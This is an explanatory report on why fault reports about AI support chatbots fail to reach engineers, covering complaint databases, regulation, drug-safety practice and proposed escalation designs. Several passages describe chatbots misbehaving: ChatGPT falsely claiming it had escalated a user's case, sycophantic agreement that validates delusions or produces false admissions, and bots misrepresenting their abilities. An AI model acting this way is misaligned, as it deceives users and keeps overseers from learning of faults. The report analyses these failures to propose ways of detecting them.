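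The FTC collects complaints but does not replace a support desk. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency doesn't respond to each one. It stores them in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with law enforcement agencies, and uses them to choose targets for investigation and spot trends in fraud. One person in FedScoop's documents wrote a second time because the first complaint had not produced a confirmation number.

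The FTC can still act on what it learns. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It has not said whether complaints prompted the order, and its spokesperson would not tell FedScoop whether the agency was using complaints to investigate any AI service.

Nobody had verified the complaints in any of the three sets. Some complainants quote chatbots as evidence, which makes verification harder. One wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed" that OpenAI stole their ideas, and another that ChatGPT had admitted to ignoring their privacy settings. A model that tends to agree with its user will produce an admission of almost anything, so these admissions are very weak evidence. But an investigator who rejected every complaint containing one would also reject the report from Pennsylvania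 about a false escalation claim, which ended with ChatGPT's explanation of its own motives.

Complaints vary widely in detail. One from Washington state gives the date, the model, the length of the session (57 minutes) and the number of exchanges (71). A bereaved parent who reported an abhorrent remark by ChatGPT had immediately deleted every conversation and kept only screenshots.

### Public posts, incident databases and lawsuits

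In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported to the FTC that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his medication. The public could read her complaint only after Gizmodo obtained it, in August at the earliest. By then, similar accounts had gone viral on social media under the name "AI psychosis", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025). The regulator had an early report, but forums and newspapers made the pattern visible.

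Public posts can draw attention to a failure very quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days of release, amid widespread mockery online. A post also lets other users recognise their own problem, which a private support chat does not. But a post needs an audience, and dull faults attract a smaller one. People are less likely to share a post about a refund that was $60 too small than one about a chatbot that calls its user divine.

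Journalists can check claims that go unchecked in public posts. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a newsletter article, retells the case of Anthony Tan, a software developer in Toronto who spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that he was living in a simulation. Tan gave his name and spoke to CBC News, so a reporter could question him and ask for his chats. Incident databases record cases even later, because they draw largely on press reports.

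Lawsuits can produce the most detail because a court can order a company to hand over chat logs and internal messages. But they require a lawyer, a plaintiff willing to wait, and usually a serious injury. In August 2025 a family sued OpenAI over the death of their teenage son that April, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. If a case settles early, the internal evidence may never become public.

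| Channel | Speed | Detail | Verification | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints | Days to file, months before outsiders see them | From one line to a full log | None before release | People who know the agency exists and blame a company |
| Public posts | Hours to days | Often screenshots, sometimes complete logs | Other users may reproduce the fault | Striking or funny failures, and users with an audience |
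| Incident databases | After press coverage | A summary | Editors check sources to varying degrees | Whatever journalists report |
| Lawsuits | Months to years | Potentially the company's own records | Adversarial, if the case gets that far | Grave harm and large losses |

All four channels depend on a person who has recognised the failure and blames the AI system for it. They give that person a way around a chatbot that blocks a report, but they can't help someone whom the chatbot has persuaded that nothing is wrong.

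### What happened to the CFPB's complaint database

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) database used to be the best public collection of complaints about automated decisions. It covers credit and debt collection, where a customer may be disputing a decision that software made. There is no equivalent database for AI assistants.

For more than a decade, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published consumers' written complaint narratives with their consent. On 14 August 2026, it stopped publishing these narratives and its charts. It argued that the narratives were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, had little public use, and needlessly harmed companies' reputations. The CFPB still collects complaints, forwards them to companies and shares them with other regulators. It has moved the older narratives to a reading room for released records.

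The agency is right that the narratives were neither verified nor representative. VAERS, the US vaccine database, has the same faults, but analysts still learned from it who was most at risk of myocarditis. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026), a data reporter, describes using the narratives repeatedly because people's own words often pointed to larger problems. The remaining category labels can show that complaints about a lender have risen, but not that many of those customers describe the same error, unless the error already has a category.

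Complaining has also become harder. According to NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, the agency added notices to its website on 4 February telling people not to complain about a credit report unless they have already filed a dispute with the credit bureau that compiled it. People see the notices even if they are complaining about a mortgage. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the three large credit bureaus and industry groups influenced the change. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) adds that the agency's latest plan would leave its consumer response team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025.

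The CFPB has a problem with volume. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million a year earlier. Complaints about credit reports grew from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The CFPB attributes this growth to credit repair firms, social media influencers, businesses that dispute accurate records, and AI tools that act for consumers, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

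Some of the complaints had merit. The credit bureaus closed 2.1 million of them in 2025 with a correction or other non-monetary relief, up from 1.3 million in 2024, although the CFPB found that companies had used the non-monetary relief category inconsistently.

### Complaints written with AI

AI makes complaining easier, which should help the people who complained least in the 1975 household survey. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of the text in 687,241 CFPB complaints came from language models. Before ChatGPT, their method flagged 1.5% of text, all of it by mistake. The share reached 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later, and is probably higher now. It was 19.9% in areas with fewer college graduates and 17.4% elsewhere, so AI may slightly reduce the class bias in who complains.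 However, the share was lower in rural areas than in cities, and differences between places may not hold for individuals.

AI also seems to make complaints more successful. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 CFPB complaints from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that AI raised the chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points. They adjusted for the fact that people who were otherwise likely to do badly were more likely to use AI, which would have made a simple comparison understate its benefit. The result suggests that companies had been judging complaints partly by how well people wrote them. Both studies needed the text of complaints, which the CFPB no longer publishes.

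AI-assisted complaints can also make more work for the people who read them. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Marc Harris (2026), chief operating officer of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, writes that AI helps some people organise their thoughts or overcome a language barrier. But it also produces rambling submissions and made-up laws and past decisions, which caseworkers then have to check. In a small sample, AI had apparently written or heavily shaped up to a third of the replies to the service's initial assessments. In the most extreme cases, paid representatives answered a six-page decision with more than 200 pages.

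Ireland's data protection regulator has also reported a surge in complaints. It advises people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which demand for a public service surged and someone credible blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases. Ten cases involved complaints to regulators. Usually, a language model wrote the text and a person submitted it. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT existed.

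Extra complaints delay the detection of a fault if they are all unrelated to it, but can speed detection if complaints about the fault increase too. In the simple model of delay, the time to an alarm is proportional to the number of unrelated complaints and inversely proportional to the square of the number about the fault. If AI doubles only the unrelated complaints, detection takes twice as long. If it doubles both kinds, detection takes half as long. The CFPB received about 38 times as many complaints about credit reports in 2025 as in 2019. A fault at a credit bureau that drew no more complaints than it would have in 2019 would take about 38 times as long to detect by count alone.

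The model also depends on people complaining independently. If an influencer gives 10,000 followers the same prompt for writing a complaint, the resulting complaints together contain about as much information as a single one, even though a language model may word each differently. AI can also remove details an engineer could use to reproduce a fault, for example by turning "the number in box 12 went blank after I pressed back" into a polished letter about "systemic failures in data integrity".

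Agencies can respond to a flood of complaints by adding staff or software, or by making complaints harder to submit. Schmitz and colleagues expect either approach to stop most floods, but barriers to submission are much faster to introduce and can shut out people with good reasons to write. They recommend preparing in advance, partly by building digital identity checks into the most exposed services. The CFPB now verifies an email address and a mobile number when someone opens an account, which should deter bulk submissions with little inconvenience to most people. Its warning notices are less targeted, since honest consumers also have to read and accept them.

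### The right to reach a person

Several laws now limit chatbot-only support, mostly in Europe.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers intermediary services, such as social networks and web hosts. Article 12 requires them to give users a means of contact that does "not solely rely on automated tools". Article 20 requires online platforms, except the smallest, to let users challenge decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account, and qualified staff must supervise how those challenges are decided. Neither article was written to deal with faults in a product's answers, and lawyers disagree about how far a chatbot that writes its own text counts as an intermediary service.

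Directive 2023/2673 has applied to financial services sold at a distance since 19 June 2026. A consumer using an online tool, such as a chatbot, can ask to deal with a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The directive covers banking, credit, insurance, pensions, investments and payments, so it helps loan applicants but not users of tax software.

The EU's general data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in many cases where an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects. This right helps an individual applicant contest their own refusal.

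Spain has gone furthest, with a customer service law adopted in December 2025 that covers large companies in most industries and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. Companies may not use a chatbot or answering machine as their only channel, and they must connect customers to a person on request. They should normally answer 95% of calls asking for a person within three minutes and resolve complaints within 15 working days. They must also give the customer a reference number for each complaint. This would make it easier to catch a chatbot that falsely says it has escalated a complaint, because the company can look up the number. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt, so there's no evidence yet on whether the law works.

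US law gives customers no general right to a human agent. In 2024 the CFPB announced plans for a rule that would have let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it never issued one. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which senators from both parties introduced in July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request, but it has not become law. Since January 2026, California has required food delivery platforms to offer a human when their automated system can't resolve a customer's problem.

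Separately, the EU's AI Act has generally required since August 2026 that people be told when they are talking to software, which would make it harder to repeat Cursor's use of a support bot named Sam. Knowing this gives users more reason to doubt a bot's answer, but it doesn't make it easier for them to reach an engineer.

### The duty to report incidents

Bommasani and colleagues proposed adverse event reporting in their report on AI policy for California. They argued that existing regulators could handle many of the risks such a system uncovered, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. Legislators have so far adopted narrower versions of the idea.

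The AI Act imposes the broadest duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people for credit or public benefits. Under Article 72, the provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider usually has up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for the most widespread harms. A business that uses the system must tell the provider immediately if it identifies a serious incident.

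These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The tax assistant probably wouldn't be covered even then, because helping someone fill in a return isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. It suggests that companies look for incidents in police and press reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and others to report them. It also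 lists collecting user feedback as an example of ordinary monitoring.

The code covers serious harm to mental health, so Allan Brooks's email to OpenAI about his three weeks of delusion might qualify today. But a company could follow these suggestions by using a web form and a press-monitoring service, without ever looking at its support chats.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents to the office, so users can do so without going through the company. However, a chatbot that tells a man to stop taking his medication would not qualify, because the definition covers only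 extreme events, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also aimed at severe incidents and requires developers to report them within 72 hours. The 72 hours start only when the developer learns of the incident, so the shorter deadline doesn't help if the developer learns of it late.

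### Does any rule make a company search its support chats?

Rights to human contact apply when a customer first reports a failure, and duties to report incidents apply much later, so a complaint can get lost in between. Suppose a customer in Spain reports the missing deduction. She reaches an employee within three minutes, gets a reference number and receives compensation within 15 working days. The company has obeyed the law even if the employee files the case under "refunds" and no engineer hears of it. An incident law wouldn't apply, because the harm to each person is too small and nobody has linked the cases.

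The gap is just as large for harms that the AI Act does cover. The hypothetical bank's lending algorithm is a high-risk use because it scores credit, and its discrimination, if unlawful, could be a serious incident. But if a bot handles each complaint as a question about one refusal, the provider may never learn that there is anything to report.

Much therefore depends on whether a message in a support log makes the provider "aware" if only a program received it. The AI Act does not settle this, and I know of no court decision on it. US rules for dangerous consumer goods, which generally concern physical products, offer one model. Under those rules, a firm has knowledge of a hazard once the information reaches an employee who could be expected to appreciate its significance, and it is also responsible for what it would have known had it taken due care to check complaints. With chatbot-only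 support there may be no such employee, but the second test would still apply.

Without such a test, a duty to report incidents can give a company a reason not to look for them. If it searches its chats and finds a serious incident, it has days to report it and may face an investigation, whereas the deadline never starts if it doesn't search.

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to search support conversations for failures. A provider could hardly claim to collect relevant data "actively and systematically" while ignoring thousands of complaints about its own system. But the article doesn't mention support conversations, and it covers only high-risk systems. The EU's general product safety law is more explicit about complaints. Manufacturers must give consumers a way to report safety problems, investigate the reports and keep a register. Lawyers disagree about whether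 this law covers software sold on its own. Even if it does, it concerns dangerous products, so it would not cover a missing tax deduction.

One California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to watch conversations, but it exempts bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

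A general duty to search support chats would intrude on customers' privacy, because the chats contain health details, bank records and other people's names. European data protection law also limits what a company may do with them. A legislator could reduce the intrusion by requiring companies to check only a random sample with the names removed, and to keep a way of contacting the customer if a reviewer finds something serious. None of the AI incident laws described here requires even this, though makers of medicines and medical devices have for decades had to examine complaints for signs of harm.

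## Which escalation designs keep reports of failures?

When a customer reports a fault, the company has to answer her and record the fault. A support desk that gives each conversation a single status, such as "resolved", marks both tasks as finished at once. If the tax company apologises for the missing deduction and refunds the user's subscription fee, her case is settled, but the February update is still dropping the deduction from other people's returns. With separate statuses for the case and the fault, an employee could close her case and leave the fault open until an engineer had examined it.

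### What drug and device makers must do with a complaint

Makers of medicines and medical devices already have to keep the two tasks apart. Suppose a patient uses the chat on a drug company's website to ask for a replacement for a damaged pack of tablets, and mentions that she fainted after taking one and spent the night in hospital. The company can send a new pack the same day, but it still has to deal with the fainting. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in force in the EU since March 2026, describes how:

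1. The company finds the remark, because it should regularly screen the websites, chat rooms and apps it runs for reports of harm.
2. It keeps the patient's own words. Staff may ask her for more detail, but should pass on an "unbiased and unfiltered report".
3. It checks that it has a harmful event, a suspected medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. If something is missing, it tries to get it and documents the attempt.
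4. It decides whether the event was serious, as any hospital admission is, and whether it was unexpected, meaning absent from the product's label. If in doubt about the label, the company treats the event as unexpected.
5. If the event was both serious and unexpected, the company normally reports it to the regulator within 15 calendar days.

If the patient volunteers the information, the guideline treats her report as implying a suspected link to the tablets, even if she says nothing about the cause.

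On a platform that a drug company runs, the 15 days start when the patient posts enough information, not when an employee reads it, so the company gains no time by leaving its chats unread. It also stays responsible for the deadline if it pays another firm to run the chat. It doesn't have to search platforms that other people run. The AI Act, by contrast, leaves open whether a message that only a program received makes a provider "aware" of an incident.

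US law is similar. The federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) requires companies to review reports of harm from any source and to keep the records, including raw data and correspondence, for ten years. If a company fails to do this, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw its approval of the drug. A report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm, so companies have one less reason to avoid making a record.

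eCFR's *Control of records* requires medical device manufacturers to document how they reviewed, evaluated and investigated complaints about a possible failure. When they investigate a complaint, they must record any corrective action separately from any reply to the customer, which helps prevent a reply from being mistaken for a fix. They don't have to investigate the same problem twice, but must record why a new investigation was unnecessary. An older version of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, also required the name of the person who decided not to investigate.

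Manufacturers must also decide whether they have to report each complaint to the FDA and, according to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide, document the decision even when the answer is no. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* covers deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, so a near miss can be reportable. eCFR's section on five-day reports covers more urgent dangers, which a manufacturer may discover by analyzing trends rather than from a single complaint.

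| What the company learns | US deadline |
|---|---|
| A serious and unexpected reaction to a drug | 15 calendar days |
| A serious reaction, if a distributor reports to the drug's maker instead of the FDA | 5 calendar days to tell the maker |
| Other reactions to a drug | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year |
| A death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction involving a device | 30 calendar days |
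| A device problem that needs action to prevent substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |

Under the Government of Canada's guidance *Handling complaints about medical devices (GUI-0065)*, a company that receives an incomplete complaint is responsible for following up on the missing information. This duty would help with vague complaints.

These rules have not made reporting complete. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of adverse drug reactions and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Many of these reactions presumably never reach a company because a doctor or patient doesn't recognise or report them, and rules about handling complaints can't prevent that.

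### Reporting without going through the bot

A company can offer a form, an email address or a menu command that users can open at any time without first talking to the bot. This mainly helps people who would otherwise give up. Dai and colleagues suggest putting a "submit report" option beside each interaction or sending it in a follow-up message. Unlike a thumbs-down click, a report could describe weeks of conversations as well as a single answer. Their example is a user who writes that a model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks.

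The evidence for open routes is better than for most other designs. Anthropic credited a command of this kind with helping it find the Claude Code faults. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' written comments on an AI note-taking tool used during appointments. The comments revealed types of error that might affect patients' safety. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes emails that alerted OpenAI's leaders to ChatGPT's effect on some users. Those emails also bypassed the support desk, although nobody had designed that route for the purpose.

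A form is cheap to build, but someone has to read the submissions. Its main weakness is that people use it only if they think they have found a fault worth reporting. Users rarely click on ratings, so a button alone would probably bring in few reports.

### When the bot should hand over

A bot can hand the conversation to a person when the customer asks for one, repeats herself, says someone has been harmed, or says the product is wrong. Fin's default rules cover requests for a person and customers stuck in a loop, and a business can add rules for the other two cases.

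The last trigger works only if it doesn't depend on the bot agreeing with the customer. A bot with the same outdated tax table as the product will classify her report as mistaken. The drug guideline avoids this problem by requiring companies to record a suspected reaction before anyone has established the cause.

If the two additional triggers applied to 2% of 100,000 monthly conversations, the extra handoffs would cost $12,000 to $24,000 a month at Fin's estimate of $6 to $12 each. The company could save most of this by involving a person immediately only when a customer mentions harm. For other claims that the product is wrong, the bot could file a record for the engineers and continue the conversation. If customers mentioned harm in a tenth of the 2%, the handoffs would cost $1,200 to $2,400 a month.

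A handoff to a person still fails if that person sends a stock reply, as seems to have happened to Allan Brooks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who studied Brooks's transcript, recommended that the company staff its support teams with experts trained to handle experiences like his, according to Wilkins's *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*.

### A receipt with a case number

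ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had alerted OpenAI's staff, and he had no way to check. A company can prevent this by having its ticket system, not the language model, issue a case number whenever someone files a report. The bot may then say it has escalated a customer's case only if it can show her the number.

To enforce the ban, a second program could read each message before the customer sees it and block any claim of escalation that has no matching ticket. The program would need to recognise the general meaning of a message rather than search for forbidden phrases, because a model can make the same promise in many ways. Once it recognised a claim, checking it would be easy, because the program would only have to look up whether the ticket exists.

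Adler also advises companies to stop misleading users about what their chatbots can do. Stanford researchers studied the chat logs of 19 people drawn into delusions and found that all of them had seen a chatbot misrepresent its sentience or abilities. The researchers recommend that developers prevent or limit such messages. The 19 were not ordinary support customers, so we can't infer from their logs how often a support bot invents a ticket.

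A receipt is one of the cheaper safeguards, but it proves only that a record exists. It would be more useful if the customer could look up the receipt number and see whether anyone had examined the fault. The number should also stay the same when the customer adds information, as US rules require for drug reports. Otherwise the second message may look like an unrelated case.

### A separate program that reads every conversation

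A classifier can check every transcript for whether the customer describes something the product did that might be wrong. It should ignore whether the bot's answer satisfied the customer. It should run separately from the support agent, with different instructions, and send its results to the people responsible for the product. This could recover reports that the support desk misfiled or explained away, and reports that a bot falsely claimed to have passed on.

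*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a small test of a similar arrangement. The researchers asked a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.1, to look for signs of a parasocial relationship (a one-sided emotional attachment). The model judged each user message and chatbot reply in light of the conversation so far, repeating each judgement several times independently. The researchers concluded that models arguably prone to such relationships also seem able to detect them.

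This is encouraging, because a company may well use the same model for its support bot and its classifier. But while an emotional attachment shows in the transcript, the only evidence of a missing deduction may be in a document the classifier isn't given. Repeated passes also help mainly with random errors. If the model has wrongly learned that a deduction no longer exists, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

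Someone must also be responsible for acting on a classifier's results. OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but Adler told Nolan that companies need to define the behaviour they don't want, measure whether it is happening and then act. The tax company could borrow the device makers' rule and require a written decision on each group of flagged conversations, including a reason if nobody investigates.

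Dai and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic system that sorts a batch of Claude conversations into groups of similar ones, which Claude then labels. Nobody has to define a fault beforehand, so Clio can reveal uses that Anthropic did not expect. A rare fault could still go unnoticed in a large group, such as one labelled "questions about tax refunds".

Reading every transcript takes computing power and raises privacy questions. The results also need manual review, and the Stanford researchers caution against trusting proportions from automated labels without it.

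### How many closed cases should people read?

To find the kinds of fault that a classifier always misses, the company can have people read a random sample of conversations that closed because the customer stopped replying.

Suppose a share *p* of these conversations hide a report of a fault. The chance that a reviewer who reads *n* of them finds none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have at least a 95% chance of finding one, the company needs to bring that number down to 5% or less:

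*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 1% of the conversations contain a hidden fault, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At three minutes per conversation, one person could read the sample in about 15 hours.

| Share of closed conversations that hide a fault | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

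The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read about. If they recognise half, the company has to read 598 conversations instead of 299. The calculation also counts faults of every kind. If the missing deduction accounts for a tenth of the hidden faults, the company would need to read 2,995 conversations to have the same chance of finding it. Two examples are much more persuasive than one, and the same chance of finding two, for a fault hidden in 1% of conversations, requires reading 473.

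If reviewers find no faults in a sample of 299 conversations, and would have recognised any that were there, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the conversations it sampled from contain one.

The company can save time by concentrating its sample on conversations where it expects trouble. If all the hidden faults were in the "refunds" folder, and that folder held a tenth of the closed cases, reading 29 conversations from it would be enough. But a company that read only that folder would miss faults it had not thought of, so part of the sample should be drawn from all closed cases.

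Reviewers will do better if they read the customer's message before the bot's answer, because a fluent explanation could persuade them too. They should also check disputed points against the tax authority's rules instead of the company's help articles.

### Asking people who stopped replying

Some silent customers never typed anything that a reviewer could recognise as a fault, so the company has to ask them. It could write to a random sample a few weeks later and ask whether the answer turned out to be right and whether anything on their return had looked wrong. It could also ask people who cancel whether they had seen anything wrong on their return.

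Asking people brings out problems they wouldn't otherwise mention, as it did in the 1975 household survey. Fin can send a message after four minutes of silence, but that is too early for a customer who will discover the error only when she compares two returns. The tax company would do better to ask her after she has received her refund.

The drawbacks are irritated customers and a low response rate. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, so their answers aren't a reliable measure of how many customers have had a problem. A single reply that mentions a missing deduction would still be worth investigating.

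### Matching reports to recent changes

Customers rarely know that a company has changed its software, but the company does. If each report automatically includes the date and the software version, an analyst can compare reports from before and after an update.

A comparison over time can mislead, because the number of questions about refunds rises every spring. The company can avoid this by giving an update to a random half of its users first. Suppose 17 of the first 20 complaints about small refunds come from users with the update and three from users without it. If the update made no difference, a split at least this lopsided toward users with the update would occur only about once in 800 trials. The company would therefore have strong evidence after 20 complaints that the update made a difference, without knowing how many complaints it normally receives.

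This design can link reports that are too vague to mean much individually, but it requires releasing updates more slowly. It doesn't help with a fault that was present from the start, or one that appears because the software doesn't reflect a change in tax law.

### Planted complaints

A company can measure how many reports reach its engineers by sending some itself. Each month, its staff could write 100 test complaints about known faults, submit them through the chat window customers use, and count how many appear on the engineers' list.

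If 40 of the 100 test complaints arrive, the channel probably passes on between 30% and 50% of such reports. The company could then estimate that 20 genuine reports on the list represent about 50 that customers sent. If no test complaint arrives, the pass rate is probably below 3%. Duplicate reports can't be used to estimate losses in that case, because that method requires at least one report to get through. The company can also use the pass rate to estimate the delay that lost reports cause. In the simple model of delay, a bot that passes on 40% of fault reports instead of 80% makes the company wait four times as long, if other complaints get through as before.

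OpenAI offers something similar in Presence, its platform for support agents. Before launch, businesses can run simulated conversations, including unusual and high-risk ones, and automated graders check whether the agent escalated when appropriate. This is useful, but a planted complaint also tests what happens after the agent escalates correctly, when a human employee might file the case under "refunds".

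Test complaints can easily be too clear. An employee who knows about the missing deduction will probably name it, while a real customer writes that her refund looks small. To avoid this, the company could reuse the wording of old complaints, with personal details removed. It would also have to keep the tests out of its ordinary statistics and tell the engineers which reports were planted before they spent much time investigating them.

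### A combined design for the tax assistant

Suppose the tax company gave its February update to half of its users. In March it has 20,000 support conversations that would normally end when the customer stops replying, and 200 of them are about refunds reduced by the missing deduction. These figures are made up, but they show how one design can keep reports that another loses.

Twenty customers press a "report a problem" button. Another 30 tell the bot that the refund figure is wrong, and the bot creates a record even though it assesses its explanation as correct. All 50 get a case number, and the software attaches the version and, with their permission, the return. The other 150 read the bot's article about why refunds vary and leave.

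The classifier reads the remaining 19,950 conversations. If it recognises 90% of the fault reports and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, it finds 135 of the 150 reports and adds 198 false flags. The company now has records of 185 of the 200 customers. The correct flags all concern refunds and come from users with the new version, while most of the false flags concern unrelated subjects.

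An engineer compares the versions, finds the fault and withdraws the update. Support staff can then write to the customers who received the wrong explanation. These customers need to correct their returns, even though their cases looked closed.

The random review adds little here, because only 15 fault reports remain among about 19,600 unflagged conversations, and a sample of 299 has a 20% chance of including at least one. But if the classifier relies on the same outdated tax table as the bot and misses all 150 reports, that chance rises to 90%. The main reason to spend 15 hours on the review is therefore to catch a classifier that has failed completely.

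The planted complaints would show which of these situations the company was in, at least for the kinds of fault its staff thought to test.

Other affected users never contacted support, and their number is very uncertain. It would be about 400 if a third of affected users complained, as in the household survey, and more than 3,000 if only 6% did, as in the drug studies. To reach them, the company would have to ask a sample of all its users about their refunds, not only those who had used the chat.

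### Tested designs and proposals

Companies already use parts of several designs, but the evidence rarely concerns the share of fault reports that reach an engineer.

| Design | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report route that avoids the bot | In use; Anthropic credits it with helping to find real faults | Reading spam and duplicates |
| Handoff triggers | In use for requests and frustration; businesses can add others | Staff time |
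| Case number and a ban on false claims | Case numbers are common; the ban is a proposal in line with Adler's advice | Some engineering |
| Separate classifier | Small test on parasocial conversations; OpenAI uses classifiers to analyse its support tickets | Computing, false flags, privacy |
| Random review of closed cases | Some businesses have audited Fin this way | Staff time |
| Follow-up of silent customers | In use within minutes of the last message; later follow-up is a proposal | Annoyed customers |
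| Matching reports to changes | Developers compare versions in A/B tests; applying this to support records is a proposal | Slower releases |
| Planted complaints | Simulated before launch; testing the whole live route is a proposal | Staff time |

Adler based his recommendations on a close reading of one case rather than an experiment, but they are fairly convincing because each addresses a failure documented in the transcript or the emails. Adler also suggested, according to Nolan, that chatbots gently encourage users to end long sessions and start new ones. That might prevent some delusions, but it would not help anyone report them.

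### False alarms, privacy and abuse

Under the combined design, the tax company would have 383 records to check in March, more than half of them false alarms. At five minutes each, they would take about 32 hours. The random review would bring the total to 47 hours, a little more than one employee's working week. A company with millions of conversations would need a larger team or stricter sorting.

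Drug companies limit this kind of work by giving the most attention to events that are both serious and unexpected, and they can leave many of the others for a periodic report. An AI company could do the same by keeping a list of known faults. Another report of a known, minor fault would add one to a count, while a new kind of harm would go to an investigator within days.

Privacy is a harder problem, because customers may not expect anyone to read their chats. The company could replace customers' names with codes before a review, as US drug companies do for patients in their reports to the FDA. Someone must still be able to match a code to a contact address when a reviewer finds a danger. Keeping no link between chats and customers, as on OpenAI's phone line, would protect customers' privacy better, but the company couldn't contact them about the danger.

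An open report route also invites abuse. Dai and colleagues give the example of review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. The drug guideline requires evidence that the patient and the reporter are real people, and a username alone isn't enough. An AI company can verify reports more easily, since it can often check its own records to see whether the reported conversation took place. People can still provoke a bad answer on purpose, but that answer may reveal a real fault.

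### Will better models make handoffs unnecessary?

In July 2026, OpenAI's phone agent was resolving three-quarters of issues without human help. If agents keep improving, they may soon answer nearly every question at least as well as an employee. A company could then reasonably argue that most handoffs waste the customer's time.

This is a good argument against using handoffs as the only way to record a fault, but faults still need to be recorded. Even a perfect explanation of why the refund is too small doesn't undo the February update. Bommasani and colleagues point out that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious adverse outcome.

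Better models could also improve the reports. A capable agent might rerun the customer's return on the old and new versions, confirm that the deduction has disappeared and send both results to the engineers without involving a support employee. But the company has to give the agent access to both versions and to the engineers' fault list. If the company judges the agent only by its resolution rate, that rate will give the company no reason to grant this access.
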